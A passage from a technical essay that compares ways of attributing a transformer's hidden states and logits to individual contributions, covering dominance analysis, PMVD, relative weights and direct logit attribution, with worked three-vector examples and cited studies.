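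For the order A, B, C, the missing amounts are 1 and 1, so the reciprocal is 1. For B, A, C, they are 15.4 and 1, and the reciprocal is 0.065. The two orders that begin with A get 87 percent of the total weight, which increases A's share considerably:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection share | 47.1% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| General dominance | 60.6% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| PMVD | 87.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

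Feldman chose these weights so that a predictor with a coefficient of zero always gets a share of zero, a requirement called exclusion. General dominance violates it. If y depends only on x_2, and x_1 is correlated with x_2, then x_1 explains some of the variation in y when it enters first, so it gets some credit. Feldman considered a predictor like x_1 spurious. Grömping agrees that such a predictor is useless for prediction when the other predictors are available, but objects that it may still be an indirect cause of y. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, accordingly recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction.

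PMVD also has the practical drawback that its shares can vary more from sample to sample than LMG shares. Grömping simulated regressions with four predictors, drawing 500 samples for each setting. PMVD shares varied distinctly more when the predictors were positively correlated, but usually slightly less when the correlations were moderately negative.

The dispute seems not to arise for hidden states, where every contribution has a coefficient of one. But it does arise if the predictors are the projected value vectors, because their coefficients are the attention weights. Most language models prevent a token from attending to later tokens, so later tokens have a weight of exactly zero. Their projected value vectors may still resemble the head's output, and general dominance would then give them credit. Grömping's argument cannot justify this credit, because she defends LMG's behaviour as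 a precaution when the causal structure is unknown. In these models, it is known that a later token cannot affect an earlier hidden state, directly or indirectly.

### The same average in two different games

The projection share and general dominance are both Shapley values. They average the same kind of gain over the same orders, but they give different results because they define the payoff of an incomplete group differently. For the projection share, the payoff is the squared norm of the group's sum. General dominance fits new coefficients for every group, and its payoff is how well the best combination approximates the full output.

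It is possible to measure fit without changing the coefficients. If p is the sum of the group's contributions, the fit is ‖o‖² − ‖o − p‖², the reduction in squared error compared with a prediction of zero. These are the payoffs in the example:

| Group | Squared norm of the sum | Fit with coefficients of one | Fit with new coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 10 | −2 | 1.60 |
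| C | 11 | −1 | 2.27 |
| A and B | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| A and C | 19 | 7 | 16.10 |
| B and C | 5 | 13 | 16.22 |
| All three | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The first two columns are very different, but both have Shapley values of 8, 4 and 5, which are the inner products of A, B and C with the output. This equality holds for any set of vectors. The fit with coefficients of one is 2⟨p, o⟩ − ‖p‖². Adding c_i always increases the first term by 2⟨c_i, o⟩ and increases ‖p‖² by ⟨c_i, o⟩ on average, so the fit increases by ⟨c_i, o⟩ on average. General dominance therefore reduces to the projection share when the coefficients stay at one instead of being refitted.

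With only two contributions, the effect of refitting has a simple form. Grömping's formula for two predictors, in terms of vectors, is

general dominance of c_1 = ⟨c_1, o⟩ + ½ cos²(c_1, c_2) · (‖c_2‖² − ‖c_1‖²),

before dividing by ‖o‖². The first term gives the projection share. The second transfers credit from the longer contribution to the shorter one, and the transfer grows as they become more nearly parallel or opposite. For (0, 3) and (4, −3), whose projection shares are 0 and 100 percent, the transfer is 2.88 out of 16, so the shares become 18 and 82 percent. For the numbers 10 and −9.9, whose projection shares were 100 and −99, general dominance gives each number one half.

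With dominance weights, the shares no longer become huge when contributions cancel, and a contribution that cancels part of another gets some credit. But the equal split between 10 and −9.9 has little to do with how they cancel. They get equal shares because either number alone can be rescaled to equal their sum, 0.1, and 10 and 9.9 would get equal shares for the same reason.

In a forward pass, the network computes its output once from a given input. It adds the contributions with fixed coefficients, and nothing in the layer doubles A if B and C are missing. Later layers may react to a missing contribution, but there is no reason to expect them to restore the old hidden state as closely as possible. The projection share therefore uses the more appropriate payoff for dividing up the output of an unchanged network.

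Refitting is better suited to measuring what information a group of contributions contains, or what a network could do with that information after retraining. In the BERT experiments by Mickus and colleagues, for example, BERT's own output layer could make almost no use of the MLP term alone, but a newly trained classifier could use it.

### Very short contributions with large shares

When the coefficients are free, the length of a contribution doesn't affect what it can explain. Suppose two contributions are 0.999 and 0.001 times the output. Either can be rescaled to match the output exactly, so general dominance gives each 50 percent, although their projection shares are 99.9 and 0.1 percent. PMVD does better. For two predictors, it divides the cross term in proportion to their squared norms, and the smaller one's share approaches 0.0001 percent as the vectors become parallel.

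An attention head may give tiny weights to hundreds of tokens. A tiny weight shortens a token's projected value vector without changing its direction, so general dominance treats the vector as if the head had attended to it strongly. A token with a weight of one billionth can get a substantial share, even though a weight of exactly zero would give it none. The measure therefore does not reflect most of the information in the attention weights.

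General dominance also depends on how one divides the output. If B and C come from the same word and are added first, their sum (2, 0, 1) explains 16.2 alone and adds 1 after A. The merged vector gets 51 percent, compared with a total of 39 percent for B and C when they are separate, and A falls from 61 to 49 percent. A's projection share stays at 47 percent. Using general dominance to compare words with different numbers of tokens could therefore be misleading.

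### Long contexts exhaust a head's dimensions

A larger problem appears when there are more contributions than dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's value vectors have 128 entries. The output matrix turns each into a vector with 4,096 entries, but a linear map cannot increase the number of independent directions, so all of the head's projected value vectors, and its output, lie in a space of at most 128 dimensions.

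*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses this limit to show that attention weights are not unique when a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. Infinitely many sets of weights then produce the same output, even if the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. With 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 383 independent directions without changing their total or the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a way to make the weights unique by removing the components that don't affect the prediction. The resulting numbers may no longer form a probability distribution, so the paper proposes a different projection that avoids this.

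In general dominance, R² therefore reaches 100 percent once 128 independent vectors have entered the regression. Later vectors add nothing, however much the head attended to them. If every set of 128 vectors is independent, a token can get credit only in orders where it is among the first 128 to enter. With n tokens, this happens in 128/n of the orders, and the gain is never more than 100 percent, so no token's share can exceed 128/n. The limit is 25 percent for 512 tokens, 1.6 percent for 8,192 and 0.1 percent for 128,000.

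The actual share can be about half the limit even for a token that supplies practically the whole output. Suppose a head gives nearly all its weight to one token and tiny weights to n − 1 others, whose vectors point in random directions within the 128 dimensions. A group of k random vectors explains k/128 of the output on average, so the important token adds 1 − k/128 if it enters after them. Its general dominance is

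(1/n) · Σ (1 − k/128) = 64.5/n,

where k runs from 0 to 127. With 512 tokens, this is 12.6 percent. The other 511 tokens, which contributed almost nothing, share the remaining 87.4 percent. With 8,192 tokens, the important token gets 0.8 percent, although its projection share is close to 100 percent in both cases.

The important token still ranks first, because the others get only about 0.17 percent each at 512 tokens. But the measure cannot rank those others by how much they contributed, because it doesn't depend on their lengths. Small differences also become harder to estimate as all the shares shrink. Real value vectors are not random, and if they vary mainly in a few dozen directions, R² will come close to 100 percent well before 128 vectors have been added.

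Using the whole attention layer instead of one head does not help. The output then has 4,096 dimensions, but there are also 32 times as many contributions, so 128 tokens are again enough to span the space. PMVD does not help either, because once a group explains all the variance, the missing variance is zero and its reciprocal is undefined. Exclusion also loses its meaning, because a token may have a coefficient of zero in one exact solution and a large coefficient in another.

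Bell and colleagues rule out this situation by assuming at least as many observations as predictors. One way to meet this condition is to study larger parts over many tokens, for example by using the 32 head outputs of a layer as predictors, with one coefficient per head for the whole dataset. Another is to merge source tokens into fewer than 128 groups, such as sentences, though the shares then depend on the grouping.

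Bell and colleagues also show how to use their method with ridge regression. The ridge penalty on large coefficients would make a vector's length matter again, because a very short vector needs a large coefficient to explain much. For a transformer, it would make more sense to penalize coefficients for differing from one than for differing from zero. As that penalty becomes stronger, the coefficients approach one and general dominance approaches the projection share.

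### The cost of every subset

Each additional predictor doubles the number of subsets. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that ten predictors already require 1,024 regressions. The 32 heads of one layer would require more than four billion, and 512 source tokens would require far too many to compute exactly.

The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. Bell and colleagues make this much faster with two standard techniques. They compress the data so that it has only as many rows as predictors, then use a matrix factorization that gives the coefficients for every stage of an order with about as much computation as one regression. With 100 predictors and 100,000 observations each for fitting and testing, an order took 67 milliseconds instead of 33 seconds. In a test with 1,000 predictors and a million observations each for fitting and testing, they sampled 29,696 orders in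 under four minutes on four graphics processors, after 27 seconds of preparation. The estimated error of the whole set of shares was just below 0.001.

They also pair each order with its reverse, so that a predictor that enters early in one enters late in the other. On well-behaved data, the estimates often settled more than twice as fast with this pairing, but it helped little when the predictors were strongly correlated. For the projection share, a single pair gives the exact answer. In the three-vector example, the order A, B, C and its reverse average to 8, 4 and 5. With refitting, the same pair gives 8.4, 7.0 and 1.6 instead of the correct 10.3, 3.2 and 3.5.

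Testing the regression on new data can make general dominance negative. Bell and colleagues give an example with three correlated predictors whose true coefficients are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1, with 50 observations for fitting and 50 for testing. The third predictor alone had an R² of −0.43, so its predictions were worse than always predicting zero. The three shares were 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, which add up to 0.92. A negative share here indicates poor generalization, not cancellation in the output.

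### Vector outcomes and other models

Ordinary regression predicts one number for each observation, but a hidden state is a vector. For a single token, one can treat the vector's coordinates as the observations, and across many tokens, one can treat each coordinate as a separate outcome. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, extended dominance analysis to several outcomes by setting out minimal criteria for a suitable generalization of R². They showed that one predictor can dominate another in separate regressions but not in a joint analysis of all the outcomes, or in the joint analysis but not in the separate regressions. They recommend the joint analysis to researchers who want to account for correlations among the outcomes.

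If R² is the total explained variance over all coordinates, complete dominance in every coordinate carries over to the total, because the gains add up. The disagreement can arise only with measures that treat correlated outcomes differently from a plain sum. For hidden states, the sum matches the squared norm and has the same bias towards very large coordinates.

Fitting a separate coefficient for each coordinate would also make the regression more flexible. Suppose a contribution is nonzero only in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate of the hidden state varies with the first across tokens. The regression could use the contribution to predict the second coordinate and give it credit there, even though the contribution added nothing to that coordinate. Using one coefficient per contribution for all coordinates prevents this.

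Acemoglu and colleagues recently extended the method to generalized linear models, a family that includes regressions for counts and yes-or-no outcomes. They replace R² with a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They want a measure of fit that is zero without predictors, so that the shares add up to the fit of the full model, and that never falls when a predictor enters, so that no share is negative. They also want it never to exceed one. With fixed coefficients, the fit can fall when a predictor enters, as in the example, where B alone has a fit of −2. Dropping this requirement is reasonable for a network whose coefficients are fixed, because a partial sum can be further from the output than zero is.

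Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *qshap*, divide R² among the inputs of boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. They compute exact Shapley values without training a new model for each subset. When an input is missing, their method averages over the branches at each split that uses it, weighted by how many training examples went each way. This is closer to what we want for a trained transformer, because the model stays fixed and only its inputs become unknown. But the algorithm depends on the structure of the trees, so it does not work for attention layers.

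No published study appears to apply general dominance to the contributions in a hidden state. Cunningham and Cirone compare their contribution weights with attention weights and two norm-based measures, but none of these refits coefficients. A small test would be easy to run on the four terms of BERT's hidden states, with one coefficient per term and many tokens as observations. It would need only 16 subsets, including the empty one, and would not run out of dimensions. Comparing the results with the terms' variance shares would show how much refitting changes the terms' shares in a real network.

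## Relative weights: a fast substitute

If predictors are uncorrelated, there is no need to average over subsets, because each predictor explains a share of the outcome's variance equal to its squared correlation with the outcome, and these shares add up to R². Several fast methods use this fact. They replace the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins, measure how much variance each stand-in explains, and divide that explained variance among the original predictors. The most widely used of these methods is called relative weights. *The Johnson relative weight*, from the manual for statistical software by CEA, the French atomic energy agency, presents relative weights as a way to estimate Shapley values when a model is roughly linear.

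### The closest uncorrelated vectors

Scale each predictor to length one, and write the results as the columns of a matrix X. The inner products of these columns form a matrix P, which contains the cosines between the predictors. Infinitely many sets of orthogonal unit vectors span the same space. In 1966, R. M. Johnson proposed using the set whose members have the smallest total squared distance from the predictors they replace:

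Z = X P^(−1/2).

Here P^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is P, and P^(−1/2) is its inverse. Since all the vectors have length one, minimizing the squared distances is the same as maximizing the sum of the cosines between predictors and stand-ins.

For the three-vector example, the stand-ins are about (0.94, −0.06, −0.33) for A, (0.24, 0.80, 0.54) for B and (0.24, −0.59, 0.77) for C. Their cosines with the vectors they replace are 0.94, 0.84 and 0.84. B and C change more than A because they are far from orthogonal to each other. The squared cosines of the stand-ins with the output are 0.692, 0.135 and 0.173, which add up to one.

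### Three ways to hand back the credit

Let r_j be the cosine (or correlation) of stand-in z_j with the outcome. The methods differ only in how they divide r_j² among the predictors:

| Method | Score of predictor i |
| --- | --- |
| R. M. Johnson (1966) | r_i² |
| Green, Carroll and DeSarbo (1978) | Σ_j (g_ij² / Σ_k g_kj²) · r_j² |
| J. W. Johnson (2000) | Σ_j ℓ_ij² · r_j² |

The 1966 method gives each predictor all of its own stand-in's credit. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* later derived the same numbers in work on selecting genes. The CAR (short for "correlation-adjusted correlation") score is r_i, and its square is the predictor's share. Grömping traces the method to Gibson, who hoped it would settle the dispute between Hoffman and his critic Ward over the product measure.

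When predictors are strongly correlated, a stand-in can differ considerably from the predictor it replaces. Green, Carroll and DeSarbo therefore regressed each stand-in on all the predictors and divided its credit among them in proportion to the squared coefficients. These coefficients, g_ij, are the entries of P^(−1/2). J. W. Johnson objected that coefficients from a regression on correlated predictors bring back the original problem. He instead used the entries of P^(1/2), which are the correlations ℓ_ij between predictors and stand-ins. The squares in each column of P^(1/2) add up to one, so all of each stand-in's credit is divided among the predictors. Fabbris had already proposed the same measure, as had Genizi in 1993.

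In the example, relative weights divide the credit as follows:

| | Stand-in for A | Stand-in for B | Stand-in for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains | 69.2% | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| Fraction credited to A | 0.886 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Fraction credited to B | 0.059 | 0.702 | 0.239 |
| Fraction credited to C | 0.056 | 0.239 | 0.706 |

A gets 0.886 · 69.2 + 0.059 · 13.5 + 0.056 · 17.3 = 63.1 percent. The complete results, next to general dominance, are:

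| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General dominance | 60.6% | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| Relative weights | 63.1% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| Squared CAR scores | 69.2% | 13.5% | 17.3% |
| Green, Carroll and DeSarbo | 39.3% | 30.0% | 30.7% |

Relative weights are within 2.5 percentage points of general dominance for every vector, while the 1978 method's results are far from it. CAR scores are lower for B and C because the method reduces the scores of predictors that work against each other.

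### How good is the approximation?

With two predictors, relative weights and general dominance are identical, and Wallard gives a short trigonometric proof. With three or more, they generally differ. J. W. Johnson compared the methods on 31 real and simulated datasets, and relative weights were closer to general dominance than the 1978 method was in 28 of them. A simulation study co-authored by Williams tested how often each of eight methods identified the dominant predictor. Budescu's method and relative weights did better than the commonly used methods.

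Chang and Chen (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*. They found three faults in an influential 2004 simulation by LeBreton, Ployhart and Ladd: its code could produce impossible correlation matrices, the matrices covered only a narrow range of correlation patterns, and the outcomes covered only some of the possible directions.

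Their own simulation used three to ten predictors. For each number of predictors, they drew 1,000 or 2,500 sets of eigenvalues uniformly from all possible sets, built ten correlation matrices from each set, and paired each matrix with 100 random outcomes, for a total of 14 million cases. They measured how large the errors were relative to general dominance, and how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

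R. M. Johnson's stand-ins were the best of the four kinds tested. With ten predictors and J. W. Johnson's rule for returning credit to them, these stand-ins had an average tau of 0.88. The average was 0.66 for Gram-Schmidt, which makes the predictors orthogonal one after another and so depends on their order, and 0.00 for principal components, which have no particular connection to individual predictors.

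The best rule for dividing the credit depended on two properties of the predictors. The first is how strongly they share a direction, measured by λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of P. This eigenvalue is the largest sum of squared cosines that the p predictors can have with any single direction. The second is how well the remaining predictors can predict any one of them, measured by the variance inflation factor (VIF), 1 / (1 − R²). Chang and Chen call the shared direction strong if λ₁/√p is at least 1.5, and the collinearity severe if the largest VIF divided by p is at least 4.

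| Collinearity | Shared direction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Weak | All close to general dominance, relative weights slightly ahead |
| Mild | Strong | 1978 method better, especially with more predictors |
| Severe | Weak | Relative weights clearly better |
| Severe | Strong | Both inaccurate, relative weights less so |

They therefore recommend relative weights when the shared direction is weak, and the 1978 method when it is strong but collinearity is mild. They advise caution when both problems are present.

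Relative weights work less well when the predictors share a strong direction, because the orthogonal stand-ins cannot all stay close to the predictors. Each predictor then correlates similarly with all the stand-ins, so the weights become more equal. In a dataset with seven predictors of job performance, the strongest predictor had 21.3 percent of the explained variance under general dominance, 19.1 percent under relative weights and 22.5 percent under the 1978 method. These differences are small for most practical purposes, but they changed some of the rankings.

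### A correction from 2026

The 1978 method has a different weakness, which is that it can favor some vectors over others even when the output is equally likely to point in any direction. In the three-vector example, the fractions of credit it assigns to each vector add up to 0.74 for A, 1.13 for B and 1.12 for C. On average over all output directions, A would get 25 percent of the credit, and B and C about 38 percent each. General dominance would give each a third. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, prove this relationship between the sums and the average shares. They also show that the predictor with the largest VIF never has a sum below one. In the example, that predictor is B, with a VIF of 11.1, compared with 11.0 for C and 5.1 for A.

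Their correction uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly divides each column of the table of fractions by its sum, then each row by its sum, until every row and column adds up to one. In the simulations, the corrected method began to outperform relative weights at a λ₁/√p of about 0.9 when collinearity was mild and 1.5 when it was severe. Without the correction, the 1978 method began to outperform relative weights at 1.5 when collinearity was mild and never did when it was severe. The new guidance is to use the corrected method above its thresholds and relative weights below them. Chang and Chen describe the thresholds as practical rules based on three to ten predictors, not exact boundaries.

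In the three-vector example, λ₁/√p is 1.02 and the largest VIF divided by p is 3.7, so the guidance points to the corrected method. But that method gives shares of 50, 24 and 25 percent, much further from general dominance than relative weights are, probably because B and C point in opposite directions. Chang and Chen worked out the case where every pair of predictors has the same correlation. Compared with a reallocation based on general dominance, if the correlation is positive, relative weights bring the shares too close together and the 1978 method leaves them too far apart. If it is negative, the reverse is true. The two numbers used in the guidance are not enough to describe a correlation matrix, and with only a few predictors it is better to compute general dominance directly.

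### Does closeness justify the method?

Thomas, Zumbo, Kwan and Schweitzer argued in 2014 that relative weights should no longer be used. They accepted that relative weights are often close to general dominance, and proved that the two are equal when there are two predictors, but considered the derivation unsound. They objected to the step where J. W. Johnson regresses the predictors on the stand-ins. Dividing a stand-in's credit requires knowing how much each predictor contributes to that stand-in, but the regression describes how the stand-ins make up each predictor.

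Chang and Chen reply that relative weights don't depend on this interpretation. They treat the squared correlations as one rule for dividing credit, and consider the rule useful if its results are close to general dominance. They think the ideal rule would divide each stand-in's credit among the predictors in proportion to their general dominance in explaining that stand-in, but this is as slow to compute as general dominance itself. Grömping also thinks the rejection went too far. She prefers general dominance where it is feasible and considers relative weights the most convincing of the fast methods.

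The reply reasonably defends relative weights as an approximation, but it gives no independent reason to believe the results. Wallard warns that agreement between the two methods isn't evidence that either is valid, since simple geometry explains much of it. Wallard also proposes an even simpler method, which averages a predictor's R² when it enters first and its gain when it enters last, with weights chosen to make the total correct. This gave similar results on two market-research datasets, but in the three-vector example it gives A 79 percent, B 9 percent and C 12 percent. The method leaves out what a predictor adds when it enters second, and B adds 82 percent when it joins C, even though it explains only 9 percent of the output alone and adds 5 percent when it enters last. Agreement on typical survey data therefore doesn't guarantee agreement when large contributions cancel.

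### Stand-ins for parts of a network

In a transformer, each stand-in mixes vectors that the network computes separately. The stand-in for A is 0.81A − 0.35B − 0.33C. If A, B and C come from three different tokens, no single token supplies this mixture, and removing one token would not remove it. This is acceptable for an intermediate step in a calculation, but we can't test a stand-in's credit by deleting the stand-in. The final scores also depend on how we divide the output into vectors. If we merge B and C, only two vectors remain, so relative weights equal general dominance and A's share falls from 63 to 49 percent.

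Like general dominance, these methods ignore the lengths of the contributions. Suppose two contributions have lengths 9 and 1 and a cosine of 0.99. Their projection shares are 90 and 10 percent, but their squared CAR scores are 56 and 44 percent, and their relative weights are 51 and 49 percent. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* presents giving similar scores to strongly correlated predictors as an advantage. This is an advantage when selecting genes, because a gene that correlates closely with another may be just as informative, but in an attention head it hides that one token supplied nine times as much as another.

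The bias correction is also less relevant to networks than to surveys. Chang and Chen reason that researchers often use the same predictors for many outcomes, so a method should not favour some predictors in advance. But a network's output is always the sum of its contributions, so a given set of contributions has only one possible output, and it is reasonable for a measure to favour longer contributions. For the same reason, a measure's average accuracy over random outcomes may not predict its accuracy for such sums.

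The formulas also require linearly independent vectors, because P^(−1/2) doesn't exist otherwise. They therefore can't be applied to an attention head once a text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (Chang and Chen, 2025) describes a generalization of relative weights for this situation, and proposes a faster version that skips the reallocation, as the 1966 method does. When there are more vectors than dimensions, the stand-ins are no longer orthogonal, because a space cannot contain more orthogonal vectors than it has dimensions.

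This makes the calculation possible, but the results are still poor. In the previous section's example of a head with 128 dimensions, one token supplies almost the whole output and the other tokens' vectors point in random directions. Generalized relative weights give the important token about 6 percent with 512 tokens and about 0.06 percent with 8,192, compared with 12.6 and 0.8 percent under general dominance. Skipping the reallocation raises these shares to about 23 and 1.6 percent, still far below the token's projection share of nearly 100 percent.

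Relative weights are faster to compute than general dominance but slower than projection. For p vectors with d entries each, projection shares take on the order of p · d operations. The generalized version of relative weights without reallocation takes on the order of p · d² when p is larger than d. Full relative weights also require a p-by-p table, which for 128,000 tokens would have about 16 billion entries for a single head and destination token.

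Relative weights are more practical for comparing a layer's 32 heads over many tokens. The calculation subtracts each head's average output, sums the inner products between every pair of heads over all tokens, and converts the totals to cosines. The relative weights can then be computed from this 32-by-32 matrix instead of billions of regressions. They estimate how much of the output's variation each head could explain if its coefficient were free to change.

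This procedure treats all the coordinates of all the hidden states as one long outcome, so it doesn't need a special method for vectors. LeBreton and Tonidandel extended relative weights to several outcomes in 2008, much as Azen and Budescu had done for dominance analysis. Those methods suit outcomes that, unlike the coordinates of a hidden state, are separate quantities that each need their own coefficients, such as several ratings of the same employee.

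## Effect on the logits

The norm and the projection share weight all directions of a hidden state equally, but later parts of the network respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A contribution can therefore have a very large norm and still leave the prediction unchanged.

In its last step, a language model uses one vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding direction. The token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the final hidden state, after normalization. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

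### Direct logit attribution

Since an inner product distributes over a sum, a logit splits exactly into one term per contribution. If w_t is the unembedding direction of token t, then

logit of t = ⟨o, w_t⟩ = Σ ⟨c_i, w_t⟩.

The term ⟨c_i, w_t⟩ is the direct logit attribution of c_i for token t. In a real model, one first multiplies the entries of c_i by the learned gains of the final normalization and divides them by its divisor, which one holds fixed. The three-vector example can do without both. Suppose that the vocabulary has two words, X with the direction (0, 1, 1) and Y with the direction (1, 1, 0):

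| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of X | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Logit of Y | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| X minus Y | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

B raises the logit for X the most. A has no effect on it, although A has the largest projection share, and C, the longest of the three vectors, lowers it. None of the earlier measures gave this ranking.

The ranking also depends on which word's logit is measured. B raises the logit of X by 3 but raises that of Y by 4, so it makes X less likely. A adds nothing to the logit of X but adds 2 to that of Y, so it has the largest effect on the choice between the two words. Researchers therefore often apply the method to the difference between two logits.

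As with the projection share, the score for a combined contribution is the sum of the individual scores, so the scores work at any level of detail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each attention layer's term by head and by source token, then sums the scores within each of two parts of the prompt to compare how much each part contributes to the next word.

Oskin compared this ranking by logit contribution with a ranking by activation size, in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. For each ranking, Oskin removed the highest-ranked neurons and attention channels, then divided the fall in the predicted word's logit by the average change in all other logits. With 64 components removed, this ratio was 5.5 for the ranking by logit contribution and 2.7 for the ranking by activation size. Removing components with large activations changed logits across the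 whole vocabulary. The test somewhat favours the logit ranking, since the test and the ranking both use the predicted word's logit, but it shows that activation size is a poor way to find the components that contribute to a particular word's logit.

### Long vectors with no direct effect

In the two-word example, both unembedding directions have a second entry of 1. Adding (0, 100, 0) to the hidden state therefore raises both logits by 100. This multiplies both exponentials by e^100, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total, so the probabilities stay the same.

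The same is true for any number of words. If a contribution adds 1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, its vector of logit effects has norm √4096 = 64, but it changes no prediction. Oskin removes such shifts by subtracting the average unembedding direction from w_t before taking the inner product. In the example, the average is (0.5, 1, 0.5), which leaves (−0.5, 0, 0.5) for X. The second entries of B and C, which make up most of their length, no longer affect the scores.

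Real models also have directions that have almost no effect on the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) sorted the directions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional hidden states by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, and found that the amplification drops sharply to almost zero around the 755th. Some neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already described such a neuron in a GPT-2 Medium model. Its weights had the 15th-largest norm, but its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that such directions account for a substantial portion of the hidden state's norm.

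These neurons affect the predictions indirectly. They lengthen the hidden state, which increases the divisor in the final normalization and shrinks the rest of the hidden state. The logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident. Direct logit attribution doesn't measure this effect because it holds the divisor fixed. In the three-vector example, it gives A a score of zero for X, but removing A shrinks the divisor and raises the logit of X after normalization from 0.42 to 0.77.

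Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final hidden state of GPT-2 Small, normalized the remainder and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 texts, direct logit attribution differed from this true direct effect by 49 percent of the average effect. They then replaced all the model's divisors with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model to compensate. The error in the resulting model was zero, as the algebra requires. In GPT-2 Medium, the same procedure disabled the confidence neurons. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages raised the original model's loss but did not change the new model's loss.

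### A head whose output later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with 512 entries in each hidden state.

They tracked how much of a component's output b remained in the residual stream x at later points, using the projection ratio ⟨x, b⟩ / ‖b‖². This ratio divides by the squared norm of b, whereas the projection share divides by the squared norm of the sum x. Suppose three layers add A, B and C in that order, and B's projection ratio is 1.2 after the second layer. If C removes 0.8 of B, the ratio falls to 0.4 after the third.

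On 300 random texts, the output of one first-layer head had a ratio of about 1 when the head wrote it, and the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer. The third layer's attention heads then reduced the ratio to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head's output, and together they typically removed 91 percent of it.

The researchers tested whether the six heads would write in this direction regardless of what the first head does by subtracting the first head's output from the hidden states that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. With this change, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, so most of the erasure is a response to what the first head wrote. The ratio still fell somewhat after that, which suggests that later components also contribute to the erasure.

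The researchers next applied direct logit attribution to the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. The first head's effect on the difference between the two logits had a correlation of −0.70 with the effect of the erasure. For each logit that the first head appeared to add to the difference, the erasing heads removed 0.61 on average. Direct logit attribution therefore shows large, opposite effects for the first head and the erasing heads, although little of the first head's output reaches the end of the network.

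For the final test, the researchers picked four tokens whose unembedding directions matched the first head's output, and wrote a prompt for each that led the model to predict it. One prompt, a sentence about a cupboard, ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first head favoured "bottom" over "top". But this score barely changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, so the head evidently was not using the sentence to arrive at "bottom". The same replacement severely changed the scores of the four heads with the highest attributions on these prompts.

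Each score in this case is arithmetically correct. The first head added that amount to the logit, the erasing heads subtracted most of it, and the scores sum to the small net effect. But the first head's score doesn't measure the effect of removing that head, because the later heads would then have had much less to erase. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining the method with activation patching and testing many prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious effects can average out.

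They studied one head in one small model. But Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighbouring layers in larger models, which suggests that similar errors could be common.

### Effects through later layers and on other words

Direct logit attribution measures only the direct path from a component to the logits, so it leaves out the effects an early head has through later layers. Erasure is one example of this limit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, points out that a component's indirect effect can cancel its direct effect or even give the total effect the opposite sign.

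In Oskin's experiments, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions lowered the predicted word's logit by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of those contributions. The remaining components compensated for the rest. The method also overstates the importance of late layers. The second half of the network had about twice the direct contribution of the first half, but removing the top 16 components from the second half changed 32 percent of predictions, compared with 29 percent for the first half.

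Following each contribution through the remaining layers before taking the inner product partly solves this problem. Hong and colleagues do this in DePass, holding the attention weights and neuron activations fixed. In Llama-2-7b-chat, masking the components that DePass ranked highest reduced accuracy more than masking those with the largest norms. This method would include the erasing heads' response to the first head of GELU-4L, because that response passes through the value vectors. It still omits a contribution's effect on where later heads attend and which neurons become active.

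Measuring a component's effect on only one word's logit also misses part of its influence, because a component can make a word more likely by lowering the logits of its rivals. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that attribution to a single logit misses suppressive components. It is unclear how much this matters. Oskin looked at pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. In at least 95 percent of the pairs, the word that lost at one position still received a positive net contribution there. It usually lost because the winner received more, rather than because other components lowered its logit.

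### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson, of the AI company Anthropic, consider all the logits together, so they don't have to choose a word. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they apply their measures to connections between parts of a network, but the same ideas apply to contributions because each connection adds something to the logits.

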